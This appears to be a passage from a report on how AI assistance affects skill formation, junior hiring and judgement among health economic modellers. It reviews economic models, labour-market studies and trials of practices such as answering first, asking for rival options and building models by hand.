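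When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire go to weaker experts, learn less, and later become weaker mentors. Output rises at first because machines are more productive than novices and because more experts can run a business. But growth slows permanently, and output eventually falls below what it would have been without the machines.

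In Ide's numerical example, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. By his formula, output immediately rises by 68%, but growth per period falls from about 30% to 10%, so the gain has disappeared after three periods. His discount factor implies that each period lasts ten years, so the firms that automated would have higher output for nearly three decades before anyone was worse off.

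Growth speeds up instead if automation saves the best experts so much time that they can run more projects and train more novices in total, or if new tasks emerge that need novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits a slowdown better, but he has only anecdotes about graduates moving to less prestigious firms.

Ide's main model also leaves out the possibility that AI teaches workers. The customer-support system spread the best workers' replies, which is nearly the opposite of what Ide fears, but those replies could be written down. Ide is concerned with tacit knowledge, which experts can't fully put into words. A modeller's sense that a survival curve looks wrong is probably knowledge of this kind.

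### When everyone asks AI instead

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) consider a loss that extends beyond any one firm. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a type of drug works, and knowledge of the case at hand. People who study their own case also add a little to the shared general knowledge. For example, an economist who works out why one drug's effect fades learns something that will help others assess the next drug. Almost all of that benefit goes to other people, so she ignores it when she decides how much effort to make.

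AI gives a worker good advice about her own case but adds nothing to general knowledge. With that advice available, she sensibly makes less effort. When everyone does this, general knowledge shrinks, which makes knowledge of a particular case less useful. Effort then brings even less reward, so people cut it again.

How far general knowledge declines depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by less than 4%, general knowledge declines as AI improves but settles above zero. If it cuts effort by more than 4%, general knowledge can collapse entirely, and always does once AI is accurate enough. In both cases, making AI more accurate beyond a certain point leaves people worse off.

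A response of more than 4% is very strong for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive, so a complete collapse seems unlikely in professions that enforce them. A gradual decline is more plausible. They suggest that something like it has begun, citing research showing that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum, because they now ask AI.

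The MIT Stone Center, where Acemoglu and colleagues published the paper, says the model implies a drastic policy of temporarily halting agentic AI while public knowledge recovers, then permanently capping its accuracy. A theoretical model is thin support for such a policy, particularly as less accurate advice would harm patients now. A much milder remedy is to improve how people share what they learn, which always makes them better off in the model.

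Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model used by Acemoglu and colleagues has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. This is a good objection, because some senior economists will go on teaching and writing textbooks however good AI becomes, and a few such people could keep general knowledge well above zero. The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge matters even more. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow AI to add some, the worst outcome is no longer a total loss of general knowledge, and the danger shrinks as AI gets better at original research.

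### Levelling and multiplying

Firms' incentives also depend on which workers AI helps most. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) reviews studies of two effects. One is a levelling effect, in which AI makes the user's own knowledge less important, so a novice can perform like an expert. The other is a multiplier effect, which widens the gap between novices and experts because AI adds more to the work of people who already know more.

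| Work | Result with AI | Who benefited more |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Novices and low-skilled workers solved 34% more problems per hour, and experts gained little | Novices |
| Building a web page | 95% of 50 non-programmers finished in about the same time as professionals | Novices |
| Assigning codes to medical records | Everyone worked faster, especially people with more experience of the task | Experts |
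| Rating investment funds | Ratings of simple cases improved, but explanations got worse, especially from junior analysts | Experts |

Crowston and Bolici suspect that AI narrows the gap between experts and less skilled workers when the request comes ready-made and the answer is easy to judge and needs little editing. They suspect that experts gain more when judging or editing the answer takes knowledge. If so, AI should narrow the gap in coding a half-cycle correction and widen it in choosing a model's structure.

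The small model above lies between the two, because everyone gains the same 0.3. If AI multiplied skill instead, with output of *s*(1 + 0.3*a*), a worker who delegated everything would still start with an output of 1.3, but it would fall to zero as she lost her skill.

Both effects can discourage training. Where AI narrows the performance gap between less and more skilled workers, Crowston and Bolici expect firms to hire less skilled people and train them less, especially in jobs with high turnover. The work stays satisfactory until a new kind of problem comes up and no expert is left to solve it. If AI instead helps skilled workers most, firms want experts but may have automated the entry-level work that used to train them.

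Pay could instead encourage people to build their skills. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that automating an occupation's simpler tasks raises wages for the expert work that remains, while automating its hardest tasks lets more people enter the occupation and tends to lower wages. If AI takes over the simple parts of modelling, a young economist will have more reason to become an expert, provided she can get a first job.

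### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Firms that adopt AI coding tools seem to hire fewer junior programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. It covers 5,414 multinational firms after GitHub launched Copilot, its AI coding assistant, for companies in January 2023. Early buyers had already been hiring more people, so comparing them with firms that didn't buy Copilot would be misleading. The researchers instead used the dates on which firms were due to review their existing GitHub contracts. Firms had fixed these dates before Copilot existed, and a review made it easier to buy. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for one.

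Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The firms did not dismiss more people, but they became choosier, and their new recruits to experienced software jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience. Each firm can demand more experience and offer fewer first jobs only while other firms keep training beginners.

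The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, so they are weak evidence about today's agents. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although the finding is unlikely to help sell Copilot. The results also cover only large firms, and some of the juniors they turned away may have found work at smaller ones.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used US payroll records covering several million workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while it grew by about 10% for people of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no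 comparable gap. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and it appears in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace tasks rather than to support them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data do. But the gap persists when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work and higher interest rates, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

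Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022. Even at firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% to 1.8% of staff between January 2022 and December 2024.

A hiring slowdown can also be mistaken for discrimination against juniors. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports this objection to some of the studies. Workers stay in the 22 to 25 age group for only four years, so about a quarter of them leave it each year, and if a firm stops hiring, nobody replaces them. The number of workers in their forties hardly changes. This could explain the payroll results only if the slowdown were worse in the occupations most exposed to AI.

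Other studies disagree about how much AI affects juniors in particular. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes research in which the apparent effect of AI is much weaker after accounting for remote work, and other research that finds no distinct fall in junior hiring since language models arrived. Across 110 economies, online job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

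In South Korea, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), advertisements for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, only 4.4% of them were for beginners, and leading technology companies stopped their open recruitment of juniors. The paper adds that it is hard to establish how much of this AI caused. A study by researchers at Harvard and INSEAD, covered by Stan in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (2026), found that AI start-ups hire 15% fewer beginners than other start-ups, but the two groups may differ in many other ways.

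There is much less evidence about junior analysts. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cautions against treating the payroll results as a forecast for banking or accounting. A bank could use AI to get the same analysis from fewer juniors, or more analysis from the same number. Health economists are too few to show up in data like these, so the workshop attendees' fear that firms will stop hiring juniors remains a reasonable guess.

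### The case that skills will move

Earlier technologies also removed skilled work, and people usually found other skilled work to do. Crowston and Bolici recall a paper mill, described by Shoshana Zuboff in 1988, where automation let production workers control more of the process and take over some of their managers' functions, so their jobs came to require more skill. On this view, a young modeller who no longer writes formulas will spend her time comparing model structures and questioning doctors about the disease, and will be better at both than her predecessors.

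A change to the small model shows how much this matters. In the changed version, supervising AI builds a new skill at a rate of 0.08 a year, and that skill is as valuable as the old one and decays as quickly. A worker who delegates everything still loses her old skill, but her output falls from 1.3 to 1.1 instead of to 0.3, and never drops below the 1.0 she would have produced without AI. The patient decision-maker and the impatient manager would then both be right to delegate.

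It is unclear whether supervising AI teaches people this much. The learning trials suggest that people who only approve finished work learn rather little from it. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced the share of junior technical recruits entering coding-heavy roles from 72% to 52%. But this happened because firms hired fewer junior coders, with no clear increase in other junior technical jobs. The growth in less exposed occupations is a better sign for young people's job prospects, though it doesn't show that they are learning to judge software or models.

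*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that earlier technologies such as cash machines and office software took over particular tasks but left beginners other ways into the occupation, whereas firms often use AI for the entry-level thinking that trained people for senior jobs. This contrast is probably too sharp, since office software also replaced much junior clerical work. The argument is stronger for modelling, where people have usually entered the field by building simple models.

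AI might also provide the missing practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that people won't become experts without routine work to learn from, but suggests that they could practise on simulations and learn faster than they did on the job. An AI system could invent a hundred drugs, show a junior economist two years of trial data for each, and immediately reveal how long each effect lasted. She would learn about real diseases only what the simulation got right, and she would have to pay for practice that employers used to pay juniors to do.

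## Ways of working that keep the reasoning with the person

A firm that wants to preserve its modellers' judgement can change how they use AI day to day. Researchers have tested some of the proposed practices in randomised trials, though usually on tasks much simpler than modelling. The case for the others rests on expert opinion or inference from other professions.

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Main support | Main cost |
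|---|---|---|---|
| Write the specification before asking | The AI system fills gaps that nobody noticed | One worked case | Time spent on design |
| Commit to an answer first | Automation bias, and good ideas that hide better ones | Trials with mixed results | Time, and good advice ignored |
| Ask for rival options and reasons against each | Options missing from the consideration set | Trials of related methods, with mixed results | Slower decisions |
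| Record discarded options | Reviewers cannot see what else the modeller considered | Expert opinion | Some paperwork |
| Ask for explanations | Failed skill formation | Trials on learning, mostly favourable | Less time saved |
| Practise regularly without AI | Skill decay | Inference from pilots and others | Working hours |
| Have trainees build some models from scratch | Failed skill formation | Expert opinion and inference from trials | Slower projects |

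### Writing the specification first

A modeller who asks an AI system for "a cost-effectiveness model of this drug" lets it choose everything she has not mentioned. If she first writes a specification, with headings that include the duration of the drug's effect, she has to decide how long the effect lasts before she sees any code. She then asks for one part of the model at a time and tests each part before adding the next.

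In *Unlocking the potential of past research*, Monks, Harper and Heather (2025) used this approach to rebuild two published healthcare simulations. Both simulations follow individual patients as they arrive, stay in a bed and leave. One represents a critical care unit with 24 beds. When the unit is full, emergency patients wait and planned operations are cancelled. The other, which Monks helped develop in 2016, follows stroke patients through acute and rehabilitation wards. The team chose models whose code did not seem to be online, so that the AI system could not copy it.

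They first read each paper and wrote out a design in the format of a reporting guideline for simulations, noting every gap they had to fill. Then they planned the coding in stages. In the first version, patients arrived and immediately left. Later versions added beds, lengths of stay, routes between wards, performance measures and a web page for running the model.

Monks and colleagues took some care in wording the prompts. The critical care paper describes what happens when all beds are full in a passage that covers emergency and planned patients together. Monks and colleagues wrote a separate instruction for planned patients. If every bed is in use, the patient leaves and the model reports a cancelled operation. Otherwise, the patient takes a bed.

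After each change, the team inspected the code and ran tests, such as setting inputs to extreme values. The AI system sometimes broke parts that already worked. In the third round of work on the stroke model, it removed a critical line that determined where patients went next, and the team did not fix this until the eleventh round.

A second modeller then repeated the whole process, starting from the first modeller's prompts.

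| | Critical care model | Stroke model |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of building | 22 | 31 |
| Prompts, first and second modeller | 26 and 36 | 41 and 57 |
| Lines of code, first and second modeller | 262 and 355 | 436 and 531 |
| Did the two versions give the same results? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they reproduce the published results? | No | Yes, in the experiments the team ran |

In the rebuilt model, the critical care unit received more patients and was fuller than in the original. Monks and colleagues think this is because the original authors never published the distribution they used for planned patients, so the team had to substitute another. That is plausible, but the results still did not match when the team varied the uncertain inputs by 30% in either direction and tried other distributions, so the paper may also leave out something else from the original model.

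The two modellers' versions of this model agreed to two decimal places, but neither matched the published results. Both modellers worked from the same design, so their agreement showed that the code followed the design, not that the design was right. If an economist wrongly specifies that a drug works for life, two perfect implementations will still agree.

Monks and colleagues concluded that they succeeded only because they worked in small steps, tested systematically, and had experience of simulation, healthcare and the software. This is their judgement, since they did not have a novice try the same task or time anyone coding the models by hand. They used the free 2024 version of Perplexity, an AI search and chat tool. A current system would probably need far fewer prompts, but it still could not supply a distribution that was never published.

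### Answering before seeing the AI system's answer

A modeller commits to her own answer by sketching a structure and writing down her main assumptions before she opens the AI system's version. She then has to explain each difference between the two. This should protect her from automation bias and from the trouble the chess players had in seeing past a good solution.

Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. People looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The three versions required others to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click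 a button before they saw the suggestion. The results below are for the 199 people in the analysis and cover only picking out the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, people succeeded more than three times as often when they were forced to think, but people who had no AI still did much better. These figures combine all three versions of forcing, which did not differ significantly, so they are weak evidence for answering first in particular. On the full decision, which included the replacement, the drop in following wrong advice was small enough to be due to chance.

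Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were accurate about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If these rough figures are correct, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it stops helping once the AI is right about 79% of the time. The five-point loss could be chance, but the calculation suggests saving forcing for decisions where the AI system is least reliable. For example, an economist would do better to sketch her own model structure before looking at the AI system's than to do the same for a half-cycle correction.

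Later results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which radiologists who gave their own answer first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. People may become attached to an answer once they have committed to it.

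How much time people have also matters. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read documents of varying reliability and write an essay justifying a decision. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all. With 30 minutes, people who began alone wrote better essays than those who had the chatbot from the start, but with ten minutes they wrote worse ones.

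Those who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes, and when they had 30 minutes, they also remembered less of the documents. Their ratings of their own thinking barely reflected this.

The essay task resembles conceptualisation more closely than the meals do, because it required people to weigh conflicting evidence and had no single right answer. Its results suggest that a modeller should think alone first when she has time to do it properly, but may do better to start with the AI system's draft when a deadline is close.

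### Asking for rivals and for evidence against them

If a modeller can think of only one structure, committing to it does not help, but she can ask the AI system for several, with the strongest reason against each. She can then add any of her own and run the ones that might change the decision. For the two-state model, the AI system might suggest one version in which the drug's effect lasts for life, one in which it ends with treatment, and one in which it fades over ten years.

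Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a more thorough change. Most decision support gives a recommendation and then explains why it is right. Miller argues that this fixes people's attention on one option and takes control away from them. Experts tend to use intuition to pick a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. He thinks AI should support that search for evidence and generally not give a recommendation.

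Under Miller's approach, which he calls evaluative AI, the economist might propose that the drug's effect ends after two years. The AI would then set out the evidence for and against this, such as similar drugs whose effect faded and others whose effect lasted. She could ask for the same kind of evidence about a lifelong effect, compare the two and decide. Miller intends the method for important, fairly infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Choosing a model's structure fits that description well.

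A tool that responded only to the user's own ideas would not help her find options she hadn't thought of. Miller also wants decision support to help people identify options, so asking for alternatives fits his proposal and is probably necessary to it.

Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a computer's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The computer was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

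People who saw the computer's prediction agreed with it 74% of the time when it was wrong, while those who saw only the evidence chose the same wrong price 53% of the time. When the prediction was right, the share who chose a different price was 18% among people who saw it and 24% among those who saw only the evidence. The evidence group's judgements were slightly more accurate overall and took no longer.

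The computer was wrong half the time, which favours any method that makes people rely on it less. By the same kind of calculation as before, the advantage would disappear once the computer was right about 76% of the time. It could disappear at a lower accuracy, because people who reject a wrong price may still choose another wrong one. Evidence can also mislead people, as it did for one house where it pointed clearly to the wrong price and many people followed it.

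In a newer test, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who could explore evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who received only a recommendation, and took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9.

People who received recommendations came to need less evidence before saying that a theme was present than people working without AI, while those who saw only evidence, without a recommendation, kept about the same standard. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones, but did not stop them from lowering their standard. A firm that measured only accuracy would have missed this change. A lower standard could matter for a reviewer who approves models all year, though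 the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

People can also question an AI system's plan before the system carries it out. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and other groups did both or neither.

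The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than the "what if" group, but neither differed clearly from the people who answered no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than answering no questions. They recommend assumption questions more strongly than this evidence supports. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although that group accepted faulty drafts most often, so a firm should not choose between such methods by asking staff which they like.

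These tests were about finding errors, and a "what if" question may be more useful for finding a better alternative. For example, the economist with the lifelong model needs to ask, "What if the effect ended in year two?"

### Recording what was dropped

The modeller can help the next reader by recording each serious alternative she rejected, the result it gave and why she rejected it. In the survival example, she would note that an effect ending after two years gives an ICER of about £91,000, and explain why she assumed a longer effect. A reviewer would then see both the choice and how much it affected the result.

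The support for this is the opinion of the experts at NICE's workshops, and NICE's principles include a version of it. The record takes little effort if the modeller keeps it as she works. But an AI system can list hundreds of options, so she would have to record only those that could plausibly change the decision. She should also write the reasons herself, because an AI system writing them afterwards may include sensible arguments that nobody considered at the time.

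### Explanations and learning modes

Of these practices, asking for explanations has the best support from the trials on learning. Explanations are less reliable for checking an answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations stopped people from relying too much on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An economist can use the two-state model to check an explanation of the half-cycle correction in a minute. Checking an explanation of why a drug should work for life would require most of the work of deciding the question herself.

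The main AI companies now offer learning modes, which use questions and hints to guide users through a problem, much like the guided tutor in the Turkish trial. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a trial of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than those who used ordinary web resources. There was no clear difference in neuroscience.

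OpenAI was testing its own product and had not finished the analysis. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial cannot show whether study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT. A trial that Contractor and Reyes describe has the same limitation. It covered 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, some of which used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons while the others continued with standard teaching.

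*TeachLM* (2025) describes dozens of informal conversations in which the learning modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sometimes gave answers away and handled students' confusion badly. The testers were building their own teaching system, and all three products have changed since.

A bigger problem for a firm is that staff can turn the learning mode off. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, left full answers available and tried to influence how often people asked for them. In their trial, 704 adults practised fractions and then took a test without AI. After each problem, some people saw a short note on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, but one point if they had requested the full solution.

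| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores, but the results only just met the usual standard for statistical significance. The statistical tests were one-sided, and the 95% confidence interval for the test scores includes the possibility of no effect. The points had no clear effect on either outcome. People in the points group used the assistant less, but they may have given up useful hints as well as answers.

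Access to AI did not significantly lower test scores in this trial, perhaps because the assistant gave only guidance unless someone asked for the solution. Fewer than 40% of the people in the AI-only group asked for it. A firm could copy that default at almost no cost, but an economist who has to deliver a model has more reason to ask for the answer than the trial's volunteers, who were practising fractions.

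### Practising alone and building from scratch

To stay in practice, a senior modeller might spend a day every few months choosing a model structure for an unfamiliar disease without AI, then compare it with a colleague's. The argument for this comes mainly from the pilots who struggled to navigate without the computer. The exercises should vary, because a modeller who always practises on three-state cancer models might be as unprepared for something new as the pilots were for unfamiliar instrument failures.

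Trainees need to build some models from scratch to acquire the skill. A trainee could take a published decision problem, design and code her own model, and only then look at the published one. This would give her practice in conceptualisation and a model to compare with her own. Her supervisor should choose a publication that includes all the inputs, or she may spend weeks on a discrepancy like the one in the critical care model.

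The workshop attendees' worry about newcomers supports this practice, as do the trials in which people who did the work themselves learned more. Those trials lasted minutes or weeks, so they cannot show how many models a trainee should build.

Building some models by hand may take less extra time than it sounds. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a model takes 68.5 hours with AI and 160 without. On those figures, a firm that builds one model in five by hand and the rest with AI would average about 87 hours per model, and its time saving would fall from 57% to 46%. If a trainee takes twice as long to build the hand-built model, the average rises to about 119 hours and the firm still saves 26%.

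### When checking costs more than it saves

Delegating a task saves time only if writing the request, checking the result and fixing it take less time than doing the work. Monks and colleagues had to put sample code into a prompt to show the AI system what they wanted, and they concluded that a modeller who has to write such code may as well make the change by hand.

Checking is quick when there is a known answer. Suppose a formula takes an economist 20 minutes to write but two minutes to check, by confirming that average survival comes to 5 years. Delegating it to an AI system saves her nearly all of the time. Choosing a model structure might take her two days, mostly spent thinking of alternatives and comparing them. If an AI system proposes a structure in a minute, checking it properly involves much the same thinking, so any time she saves comes mainly from skipping that thinking.

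The right amount of checking also depends on how likely a fault is. If a serious fault would create 200 hours of work for a firm after submission, a check with a 10% chance of catching one is worth up to 20 hours. If better AI reduces that chance to 1%, the check is worth only up to two hours. This supports the attendees who wanted scrutiny to ease as the tools improve. But a firm that counts only its own hours will check too little, because patients and the health service bear much of the harm from a bad model.

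Monks and colleagues think AI suits tasks that have a clear design and steps the user can describe precisely, and whose results the user can test. They consider it less suitable for tasks that have ambiguous requirements, depend on unwritten knowledge, or need safety-critical validation. This is their opinion, though it fits their experience.

| Task | How to check it | What she loses by delegating |
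|---|---|---|
| Documentation, charts and user interface | Read it and try unusual inputs | Very little |
| Coding from a full specification | Run tests with known answers | Some fluency in coding |
| Copying data from papers | Compare each number with its source | Some knowledge of the evidence |
| Choosing structure and assumptions | Work through the alternatives | Practice at judging models |

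Even the first row needs some care. One of the web interfaces in the stroke project accepted negative values for inputs that cannot be negative, and the model then failed. Trying out the interface also helped the team find a fault in the chart code.

Copying data is the hardest of the four tasks to classify. It is dull and easy to check, but an economist who reads 25 papers to find a few death rates may also notice that patients in several of the studies relapsed when treatment stopped. A firm that delegates the copying should probably still have its economist read the most important papers.
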